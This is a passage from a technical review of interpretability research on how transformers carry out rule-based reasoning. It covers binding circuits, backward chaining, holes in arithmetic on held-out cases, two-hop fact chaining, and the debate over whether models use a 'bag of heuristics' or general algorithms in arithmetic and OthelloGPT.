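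Matching and copying also fall well short of modus ponens. Given "If the switch is on, the lamp glows. The switch is on", an induction head could continue with "the lamp glows", which is correct. If the rule begins "If the switch is on and the battery is full", the same head would continue with "and the battery is full", copying the second condition from the right rule without testing whether it holds.

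### Binding facts to the terms of a rule

A model that finds the right rule and facts can still go wrong if it mixes up which fact belongs to which term. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some attention heads in four models link each variable in a logical expression to its truth value. This lookup occurred in all four, on both shorter and longer problems, and was cleaner in models for which the task was easier. The study didn't separate the results by logical rule, so it doesn't show whether the lookup works equally well for every rule.

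In *Circuit explained* (PLOS One), Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) worked out a complete binding circuit in a small transformer. Their task uses made-up functions that reorder and repeat colours. In one example, A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and the prompt gives the definition "B S D = pink blue pink". The model has to work out "A S B". The function S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

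The circuit solves this in three steps:

1. Unbind. In the definition, pink comes from D, the third symbol, and blue comes from B, the first. The circuit labels the output "third, first, third".
2. Rebind. In the question, A is first and B is third, so red gets the label "first" and blue gets "third".
3. Produce. At each step of the output, a head matches the label it needs to the colour that carries it. "Third, first, third" becomes "blue red blue".

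The labels record only positions, so the same steps work for any colours and any reordering. Tang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the function from the model's internal activations, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The model apparently takes the pattern from the prompt and applies one remapping rule to all the functions, rather than having a separate entry for each.

To test this, the researchers swapped the position labels of the two arguments inside the model. The main output head moved its attention to the wrong colour, as predicted, while random shuffling had no systematic effect of this kind. The model's accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads partly performed the same function. Because of this redundancy, removing any single head did little damage, which makes it harder to establish which circuit a model depends on.

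The model scored 94% on 2,000 new problems, each with a combination of symbols and functions absent from training. But functions with one or two arguments and at most five colours in the output allow only 64 reorderings, and the model saw at least 20,000 definitions in training, so it had almost certainly seen most of the reorderings before with other symbols. The result is therefore strong evidence that the circuit works for new content, but weaker evidence for new functions.

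The circuit handles all the reorderings in the test but relies on the function symbol being in second place. When the researchers moved the symbol to the front, turning "A S B" into "S A B", accuracy fell to chance. Tang and colleagues found a similar circuit in a second model that handled up to five arguments and longer outputs. Both models had an encoder that reads the prompt in both directions, unlike the causally masked models discussed earlier.

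Attention patterns alone are a risky way to identify binding heads in pre-trained models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested models with about a billion parameters on prompts that pair people with cities. In OLMo, removing the five heads whose attention best fitted the task lowered accuracy by 26.6 percentage points. In Pythia, heads chosen the same way interfered with the task.

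### Deriving the conclusion

There is less evidence about how models derive a conclusion than about how they find rules and facts. The proofs in *A Implies B* start with a fact, so the first word shows which fact the model selected before it states any conclusion. The MLPs had little effect in that experiment, but they may still help derive conclusions, particularly from rules with "and".

The best evidence about "and" comes from Gemma-2-27B, which the researchers tested on both "and" and "or" rules. In problems where A is true and B is false, they changed "A or B implies C" to "A and B implies C". This changes the correct fact to cite from A to B, and C from true to undetermined. Two attention heads in the same layer attended heavily to the word "and" or "or" and strongly affected which fact the model chose. Such heads seemed to be absent or unimportant in the 9B model. The researchers had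 less computing power for the largest model, so they examined its circuit in less detail.

They also trained a transformer with only three layers on these problems. It reached 100% accuracy on the test set but used different procedures for the two kinds of rule. For "D implies E", the answer was already available after the second layer, and the third mainly passed it on. For rules with "and" or "or", the third layer refined a partial answer. A single direction in the second layer's output controlled which procedure the third layer followed. When the researchers subtracted this direction during questions about the "D implies E" rule, the model consistently gave the correct first word for the "and" or "or" rule instead.

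In larger models, some components serve several tasks. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, gave Vicuna-33B short puzzles that combine a lookup with general knowledge, such as inferring from "Mary has a dog" that Mary has a kind of animal. When the model had to judge whether a statement was true, two heads added a "true" signal at the end of the statement and two others added a "false" signal. Interfering with the important heads in these circuits significantly affected performance.

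These heads seem to represent a verdict in a reusable way, but the researchers traced circuits for only eight of the benchmark's 384 tasks, choosing ones that Vicuna-33B solved with high accuracy. On the hardest tasks, which added negation, even GPT-4 scored below 40%. The shared heads may explain why a model succeeds on some tasks but not why it fails on others.

### Passing a conclusion to the next step

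In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) show how a model can chain several steps without writing them down. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to find paths through trees. The prompt lists the connections in a tree of 16 nodes, then names a goal and the root, where the path starts. A connection from A to B works like the rule "if you can reach A, you can reach B". The model gave the full correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

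The model uses backward chaining, which starts from the goal and looks for a rule that leads to it. For each connection from A to B, the first layer stores A at the position of B, alongside B itself. The model copies the goal to the final position, and a "deduction head" in the next layer finds the connection that ends at the goal and copies its starting node. A head in each following layer repeats this step with the node that the previous layer left in the residual stream, moving one level up the tree each time.

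Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation by patching. If it is right, the third layer's head should write the node two levels above the goal, and its output should depend on nothing else about the tree. They therefore replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding level. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

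Only five layers remain after the first, so the model needs another method for longer paths. It uses positions with no useful information of their own, such as commas, to work out other sections of the path in parallel, then joins the sections at the final position. Replacing the contents of these positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, a minimal effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer paths.

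The model also has a fallback, in which the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children unless they are dead ends. This shortcut doesn't depend on where the goal is, but it often gives the right next step on long paths, which have fewer branches in this dataset. The 99.7% accuracy comes from this shortcut combined with a procedure that is correct for short paths.

Backward chaining here is limited by the number of layers, which is distinct from storage capacity and bandwidth. A model can get around this limit by writing out the steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps to find paths through trees in either direction.

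Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on connections in random order, but analysed it only on lists that run from the bottom of the tree to the root. They report preliminary signs that it uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with some differences, such as where it stores information. The model also had one token for a node at the start of a connection and another for the same node at the end, and had to learn which tokens matched. We therefore can't infer that its deduction heads would work for nodes with new names.

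### Whether a circuit carries over to other wordings

A circuit found with one prompt template may not be the one the model uses with others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits for the same task across different templates in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, using tasks such as making verbs agree with their subjects and comparing numbers. Different templates triggered different circuits, and the paper concludes that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task.

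*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found more stable circuits in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, when they rated sentences. Rewording the instructions changed the circuit about as much as using a different half of the data. In one comparison, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts shared 74.9% of the connections found in either, while the circuits for two halves of the same dataset shared 65–70%. The greater stability may be due to the models' larger size or to the kind of rewording, which kept much of the prompts' structure.

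Neither study tested modus ponens. A model could also use different circuits to apply the same rule, because two sets of heads can carry out the same computation. A direct test for the logic problems in *A Implies B* would be to write the rules in ordinary English, or join their conditions with "and", and check whether the same 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B still recover most of the model's preference for the right answer.

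## What happens to cases left out of training

Researchers can check whether a model has learned a full rule by removing a group of cases from its training data and then testing it on those cases. A model that has learned the full rule should handle the missing cases about as well as the rest. A model that relies on similar cases should fail on missing cases that are unlike any in its training data.

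To test whether a model applies a rule, researchers have to remove a whole region of cases from the training data. If they remove cases at random, each one still has close neighbours in the data, and a model can do well without applying the rule. The remaining data must also contain every symbol in the test, or the model may fail only because a symbol is new to it. That could explain some of the errors on unfamiliar letters in Pirozelli and Cozman's experiment.

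### Holes in arithmetic

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tried this with arithmetic. One task was to add two numbers from 0 to 99, which gives a grid of 10,000 problems. They removed a square of 441 problems centred on 50 + 50 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on the rest. GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle, a pattern they call a hole. Lack of data can't explain the failure, because the training set still contained over 95% of the grid, and when GPT-2 was trained on a random 70%, it scored 100% on the remaining problems.

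Accuracy also dropped on the other four tasks, which included addition in base 9 and word problems about chickens and rabbits. Moving the square made no difference, and extending the range of numbers to 500, which gave 25 times as much data, didn't help either. Shrinking the square to sides of 10 did help. GPT-2 then solved every problem in it, as we'd expect if it needed a similar example nearby.

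Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to write out column addition digit by digit. Accuracy improved for all but the smallest square, and the regions where the model failed became triangular. For example, the model could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The second sum requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every problem with that step was inside the square left out of training. The model could learn 4 + 4 = 8 from the units column of other problems, but that column never receives a carry.

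GPT-2 seems to have learned a collection of partial rules. There are only 200 possible column sums (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), so a model that learns each one separately can do nearly all two-digit additions. People memorise single-digit sums too, but they can work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4, which GPT-2 apparently couldn't do.

Pre-trained models did better. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model about 56 times the size of GPT-2, from scratch on base-9 addition, it scored 30.2% inside the square, against 92% with a random split. When they started from the pre-trained version, there was no obvious hole. The hole returned when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, even though the rule was the same. The benefit of pre-training seems to have depended on the familiar digits.

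GPT-3.5, the largest model Hu and colleagues tested, scored 97.5% on base-9 addition inside a much bigger square, compared with 99.98% with a random split. They count this as another hole because the extra errors show that the model still benefited from nearby examples. The evidence is much weaker than for GPT-2, since GPT-3.5 got nearly all the problems right even though the centre of the square was 150 away from the nearest edge. It may have had a general procedure that was slightly less reliable on unfamiliar numbers or, as the paper suggests, it may have been able to draw on more distant cases.

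### A missing case that similarity gets wrong

An experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, a preprint by Andy Gray of the company Kortical, had the opposite result. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once by a fixed rule. Under the rule used here, exclusive or (XOR), a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise becomes 0.

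Three cells have only eight possible patterns, and Gray withheld the answer for one of them. The table shows what happens if that pattern is 111.

| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| None (withheld) | 111 | 1 |
| One | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| Two | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

The three most similar patterns all point to the wrong answer. Suppose a model lets the seven known patterns vote, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for those that differ in one, two and three cells. The votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 come to

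3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

If closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones, this is never positive, so similarity can't favour the right answer, whichever pattern is missing.

Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict four successive updates of a row of 101 cells. The training score ignored every position where the missing pattern occurred, so the model never received the answer directly. But a wrong value at one of those positions led to wrong predictions for nearby cells in the next update, and those predictions were scored. Gray confirmed with a separate calculation that the missing values can be worked out from two updates, but that one update contains no information about them.

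A run counted as a success if the model reached at least 70% accuracy on the missing pattern. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on the same two patterns. For the other six patterns, Gray then trained models for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded for four of these patterns, but only three and four runs succeeded for the other two. Gray analysed two of the networks with perfect scores and found that both computed XOR, with the answer appearing only after the second layer.

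### Why both results can be right

Gray claims that a transformer can learn a case it has never seen, and one clear success is enough to establish that. Hu and colleagues describe what several models did under particular training conditions, so their results don't show that the architecture makes failure on left-out cases unavoidable.

The two tasks also had very different training signals. In the addition task, no training problem depends on the sums inside the square, so a model can get them all wrong without affecting its training score, whereas in the automaton, a wrong answer for the missing pattern causes errors elsewhere.

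Gray tested how much this matters on a related automaton with 32 patterns, 8 of them withheld. When the model predicted several updates, it succeeded in all ten runs, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. When it predicted only one, which removed the indirect signal and left no evidence about the withheld patterns, it failed in all ten, as GPT-2 did. Its accuracy was 63.1%, about what always giving the most common answer would achieve.

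The holes in arithmetic are therefore less surprising than they seem. The training data fit infinitely many functions that match addition outside the square but differ from it inside. People would assume that addition also holds inside the square because it is the simplest rule that fits. The experiments show that training didn't give GPT-2 this preference for the simplest rule, so the holes reflect how it generalises rather than how much it can store.

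How a model represents its inputs also matters. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the square test with OLMo-1B, an open language model, on a linear function and on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. OLMo-1B's accuracy in the middle of the square was close to zero. They also tested a model of the same size whose attention layers also receive sines and cosines of their inputs, which suit repeating patterns. This model had no obvious drop in accuracy there on either task, even though it was pre-trained on half as much text.

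However, whether a model learns a suitable representation may depend on its training examples. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers can learn modular addition by a general method, treating numbers as angles on a circle. Hu and colleagues used the same training set-up but left a square block of the problem grid, containing 8% of the problems, out of training. In all five runs, the models had areas of low accuracy inside that square, although the same set-up gives 100% accuracy when the problems are split randomly between training and testing.

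Gray's second benchmark shows that even a model with an indirect signal may recover only some of what is missing. A small transformer had to identify two operations, such as AND followed by a shift, from examples of their inputs and outputs, then apply them to a new number. Each of the 49 possible pairs was left out of training in turn. The models scored between 88% and 94% on pairs they had seen but averaged only 41.8% on the missing pair, with a range of 9.2% to 73.2% depending on the pair. That was better than every similarity-based method in the comparison, but well short of consistent rule application.

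### Familiar steps in unfamiliar problems

Before these experiments, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an influential case in *Faith and Fate* that transformers match pieces of problems to pieces they have seen. They tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and drew each solution as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows from the values used to calculate it. They hypothesized that a model reproduces stretches of calculation that resemble ones from training instead of running the whole procedure, and so fails when a problem requires an unfamiliar combination.

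GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT 55%. GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps didn't fix this. Neither did training it long after its scores had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for direct answers and $40,000 for written steps.

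Two further findings supported the matching hypothesis. Calculations in problems the model got right had appeared more often in training than those in problems it got wrong. The fine-tuned model also correctly answered some four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from its training, but 82.3% of those correct answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps, so the steps can't have fully determined the answers.

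Some of the partial successes had a simpler explanation, since a model can get parts of a product right by learning shortcuts instead of multiplying. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 23 × 47 ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. The first digit also depends heavily on the first digits of the two numbers.

The evidence from frequency is weaker than evidence from removing cases. Common calculations may also be easier, so a model could do better on them for reasons unrelated to matching. Hu and colleagues' experiment on written addition is more direct, because the researchers controlled which steps were missing and the failures occurred where the hypothesis predicts.

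Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that long problems are bound to defeat these models. If each of n steps independently goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong step almost always ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting every step right is about 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100. The formula is correct under those assumptions, but it doesn't determine how small ε can be. At an error rate of 0.01%, a model would still get 99% of 100-step problems right. The argument also depends on models rarely recovering from mistakes, but a model that checks its work can do so. Accuracy would also decline on long problems if a model had the full rule but occasionally made mistakes applying it, so the decline doesn't by itself indicate matching.

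The multiplication scores are mainly of historical interest, since the models are from 2023 and earlier. Later work has also weakened the broader claims. Gray's automaton is a counterexample to the idea that transformers can only match what they have seen, because the training data had no examples of the missing entry.

Written steps can also help more than the multiplication results suggested, if they include the rule. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on just 100 additions of numbers with up to five digits. In each one, the model had to quote the relevant line of a short program before carrying it out. It then scored over 95% on 12-digit additions. It still chose the right rule at each step, and its errors were mostly slips in basic operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference as long as the model still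 quoted each line, but accuracy fell considerably when it didn't. The method needs a carefully designed format for each task, so it shows that a model can learn to follow a written procedure but doesn't show that it would discover one.

### Facts that never appear as a second step

Inference often involves chaining two facts. Given that Ada's teacher is Ben and Ben's city is Oslo, a model should be able to name the city of Ada's teacher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested models that had learned both facts but had never had to use one of them in a chain.

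Researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts connecting them, then trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact and on 273,600 two-step questions. The questions were all built from the same 95% of the facts, so the model learned the other 5% only as isolated facts. The table compares this model with a modified one described below. "Chained" facts are those in the 95% used in two-step training questions.

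| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| chained | chained | perfect | 100% |
| isolated | chained | improved late in training | 97% |
| chained | isolated | near chance | 97% |
| isolated | isolated | near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use an isolated fact as the first step but not as the second. This is a clear example of a partial rule, since all four rows combine two facts in the same way.

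Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the layers in which the model looks up each fact. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate entity (Ben), and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact (Ben's city). But when the model learns "Ben's city is Oslo" as an isolated fact, the lower layers do the lookup and the upper layers only pass the answer on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact.

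Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's representation of the intermediate entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. After this swap, the model answered correctly more often as training progressed, so the lower layers were producing a consistent representation that later layers could use. In the second, a linear formula predicted the final layer's activations from the fifth layer's almost perfectly for isolated facts, but much less well for two-step questions. This is what we'd expect if the upper layers only relay answers for isolated facts but do further computation for two-step questions.

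If the explanation is right, training the upper layers on the isolated facts should help. The researchers continued training only those layers, supplying the facts as internal activations instead of words. Accuracy on the questions the model had been getting wrong improved substantially, without any new two-step examples. The network's size hadn't changed, so limited capacity can't have been the main reason for its failure.

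In the modified model in the table, the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The model effectively runs the same four layers twice, so what it learns for the first lookup is available for the second. For this to work, the representation of the intermediate entity must resemble that of an ordinary input. The similarity between the two, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

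The looped model applies the rule more consistently than the standard one, despite having fewer separate weights, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. On ordinary-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, looped models scored 74% to 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 62% to 66% when both were.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) also found that looping alone left accuracy far from perfect, especially on facts absent from the two-step training questions. In that case, adjusting the model's internal representation of the intermediate entity nearly closed the gap without further training. The model's weights already held the facts and a way to combine them, but the first step's result wasn't in a form the second step could use reliably.

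These models learned from artificial datasets. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that ordinary text contains enough varied chains to avoid the problem. In its tests, models were given three people's birth years and told which other people were born in the same years, then asked for the birth year of one of those others. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, got about 50% right, where guessing would get 33.3%. Most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Missing stored facts can't explain these failures, because all the facts were in the prompt. However, a trillion tokens is little training by current standards. Dong and colleagues list 18 trillion for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model.

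## Partial rules found inside trained models

A model's mistakes on left-out cases reveal partial rules, but researchers can also look for such rules inside models that mostly answer correctly. They usually call these rules heuristics, and a collection of them a "bag of heuristics". The most detailed work is on arithmetic and board games, where correct answers are easy to check.

### Neurons that contribute to a sum

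In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Meta's Llama3-8B. With numbers from 0 to 300, it got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. It processes each of these numbers as a single token, so it has no separate digits to add column by column.

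The researchers used activation patching to locate the circuit. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied one of the numbers or the operation to the final position, where the MLPs did most of the computation. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's activations only at that position, and only from about halfway through the layers onward. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance.

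The researchers then narrowed the circuit for each operation to a different set of about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of those layers' neurons. They recorded how strongly each neuron fired for every pair of numbers and found that many followed simple patterns.

| Type of heuristic | Example of when a neuron fires |
|---|---|
| Operand range | The first number is between 0 and 50 |
| Result range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
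| Remainder | The second number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The answer has a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal (in subtraction, this raises the score of 0) |

To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the problems that fit a pattern with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as an example of that heuristic. They found that 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern. That figure alone isn't strong evidence, because the candidates included many ranges and remainders for 11 divisors, so each neuron had many chances to match one.

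Removing neurons is a better test. If a neuron helps when the first number is even, removing it should hurt performance more on 226 − 68 than on 227 − 68. The researchers removed all the neurons of one type at a time, then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the pattern and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most types, it fell less on the problems that didn't fit.

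They also started from individual problems, using each problem's numbers and answer to predict which heuristics it needed. Removing neurons that matched those heuristics lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training once the model had become good at arithmetic. So, at least from that point on, the heuristics didn't replace a general method.

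### How imprecise neurons can give an exact answer

In this illustration, four groups of neurons fire when a model computes 118 + 136 = 254, and each group adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern. The patterns are of the types in the table above, but the sum and the equal weights are simplifications.

| Possible answer | Between 240 and 270 | 5 in the tens place | Even | Leaves 4 when divided by 5 | Points |
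|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 244 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 154 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The range from 240 to 270 contains 31 numbers, and each of the other patterns fits at least 100 numbers below 1,000. Only 254 fits all four, so it scores one point more than any other number. Without the tens-place neurons, 244, 254 and 264 would tie. Real models have many more neurons with overlapping patterns, which helps explain why removing a whole type didn't make accuracy collapse.

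In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar division of labour in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given 36 + 59, the model works out an approximate answer and an exact last digit in parallel. One pathway combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

This method can be exact even though one pathway is imprecise. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number within that distance has the right last digit. With an estimate of 92, that number is 95. An estimate of 89 is 6 away from 95, so it would lead to 85 instead. The method therefore works for every two-digit sum if the estimate is always close enough and the model has learned all 100 pairs of last digits.

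The pairs of last digits need their own step because of how ordinary neurons work. Suppose a neuron receives one contribution from the first number, f(a), another from the second, g(b), and fires when their sum is positive. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

A neuron that adds a separate contribution from each number and fires when the total passes a threshold cannot fire for every pair whose sum ends in 5 and for no other pair. If it fires for both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, it must also fire for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, because the combined contributions are the same. The model therefore needs an intermediate layer of narrower units, such as one for "6 plus 9", which later units combine. Anthropic calls these narrower units lookup-table features.

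Anthropic's researchers tested the pathways by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the signal that 36 ends in 6, the last-digit pathway failed but the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. They had identified the pathways in an imperfect imitation of the model's MLPs, built from units that are easier to interpret, but they ran the suppression experiments on the model itself.

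The unit for "6 plus 9" was also active in a table of astronomical observations and in a journal citation, where the model had to infer the year from the volume number. Replacing it with the unit for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Each unit covers a narrow case of addition, but the model applies it across subjects, as it should with a general rule.

### Numbers on a helix

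In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe what seems to be a much more unified mechanism. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles. A circle with a period of 10 works like a clock face with ten hours, so 6, 16 and 26 all share a position. The full description of a number a has nine components: a itself, plus

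cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so the paper calls the whole structure a generalised helix.

Adding two numbers on a circle, as on a clock face, means adding their turns. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six-tenths of a turn and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, the sum ends at 95. That circle would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10 circle.

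Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a different sum and copying in the representation of the original first number. At the most effective layer, the real representation raised the original answer's score by 8.34. A version rebuilt from the nine helix components raised it by 7.21, while one rebuilt from a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix was about as harmful as removing the entire representation of the number.

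They then traced the calculation in GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and most of the later MLPs turn it into an answer. However, the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

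but they didn't find this computation in the model.

### Are these descriptions of the same mechanism?

The helix and the heuristics may largely be two descriptions of one mechanism. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 10 and fires only near the position for 4 will look like a neuron for "the answer ends in 4". One that responds to the circle with period 100 will look like a neuron for a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the important neurons in GPT-J as sums of waves with the circles' periods, and these approximations preserve about 75% of the neurons' performance. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 also correspond well to Claude's exact pathway, and the circle with period 100 to its approximate one. Anthropic's researchers regard the two accounts as complementary.

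Waves and helices only partly describe how these models do arithmetic. Some of Claude's units respond to sums that begin with particular digits, which waves don't describe well. Nikankin and colleagues argue, with evidence from all four operations, that wave-like features are only part of the mechanism. The helix accounts for less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses additional or modified methods. The helix also did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same size on three of five other tasks, including integer division.

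Nobody has isolated the step in which GPT-J combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, and that step matters most for consistency. If the model uses a trigonometric identity, it treats every pair of numbers the same way. If it uses lookup-table neurons instead, individual entries could be missing or wrong. Both mechanisms could produce the same helix for the sum, so finding that helix doesn't show that the model uses one rule for all cases.

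### A board and the rules that compute it

The same question arises with OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Researchers trained it on lists of random legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

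OthelloGPT never receives the board as input, but simple classifiers can predict from its activations whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent. When researchers edit this internal board, the model's predictions change to fit the new position. The model therefore uses a representation of the board, but these experiments don't show how it computes that representation.

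*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a research training programme run by Neel Nanda, proposes that OthelloGPT uses many local rules. Under one rule, roughly, if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player after the move. This is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the opponent. When the rule fails, the model still identifies the right owner, but in later layers than usual.

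The local structure is clearer in how the model chooses moves. By the report's count, 1,036 patterns of discs make some move legal. Researchers found 610 neurons that detected groups of these patterns with a score above 0.99, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% under a looser standard. Removing pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 points on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Removing pattern neurons in the last layer raised the corresponding move's probability by 15 points, so those neurons hold it down.

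We can't tell from the number of narrow neurons whether the model has the full rule for legal moves. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is on the board, so a complete set of detectors would be the rule written out case by case. The search covered only three layers, so other components could detect the patterns outside the 90.6%. OthelloGPT's top choice is illegal only about 0.01% of the time. The report suggests that these errors might occur in rare positions that the model's heuristics handle badly, but leaves that question to future work.

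### Can heuristics add up to a general procedure?

Those who think models use only heuristics can point out that researchers have found many narrow components each time they have examined a skill closely. Removing the relevant components from Pythia-6.9B left it with almost no arithmetic ability, so there was no sign of a separate general procedure. Models could solve new problems by combining familiar heuristics in new ways. Training may also favour heuristics, because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors on individual examples and so rewards a pattern that helps with some of them before the model has learned anything more general.

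The fractured entangled representation hypothesis, from 2025, holds that ordinary training often splits what could be one orderly concept into disconnected pieces, even when the output is right. In its main example, networks produced by an open-ended search have orderly internal parts, while networks trained in the usual way to draw the same picture do not. If this also happens in language models, a model could pass every test on familiar cases and still generalise poorly.

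There is evidence that heuristics don't explain everything. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report that the transformer in the chess engine Leela represents the best moves several steps ahead, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This is hard to explain as a set of simple responses to the current board. Song and colleagues' copying network, discussed earlier, is another counterexample, because its matching rule works for any token.

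Others accept that models consist of heuristics but deny that this rules out a general procedure. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* compares the model to an electronic circuit that adds numbers in parallel. Each part of the circuit performs a simple logical operation that doesn't look like addition. Likewise, an ordinary program for checking legal moves runs many local checks in sequence. If a machine did all the checks at once, an observer might mistake them for a mass of unrelated rules.

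Running many approximate rules in parallel may be close to the best that a transformer's design allows for tracking an Othello board. The obvious method is to update the board after each move, which can take up to 60 steps in sequence, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers. Another commenter points out that a component that worked out which discs to flip would need its own results from earlier moves, and a layer can't use its own earlier outputs as inputs.

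The first commenter also offers a criterion from the theory of computation, by which a collection of circuits counts as an algorithm if a short program could generate all of them. A table of all 100 sums of two digits qualifies because one short instruction generates it. If seven arbitrary entries were missing, the description would be longer because it would have to list the exceptions. A shorter description therefore suggests that the heuristics cover their cases systematically.

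### Looking for gaps

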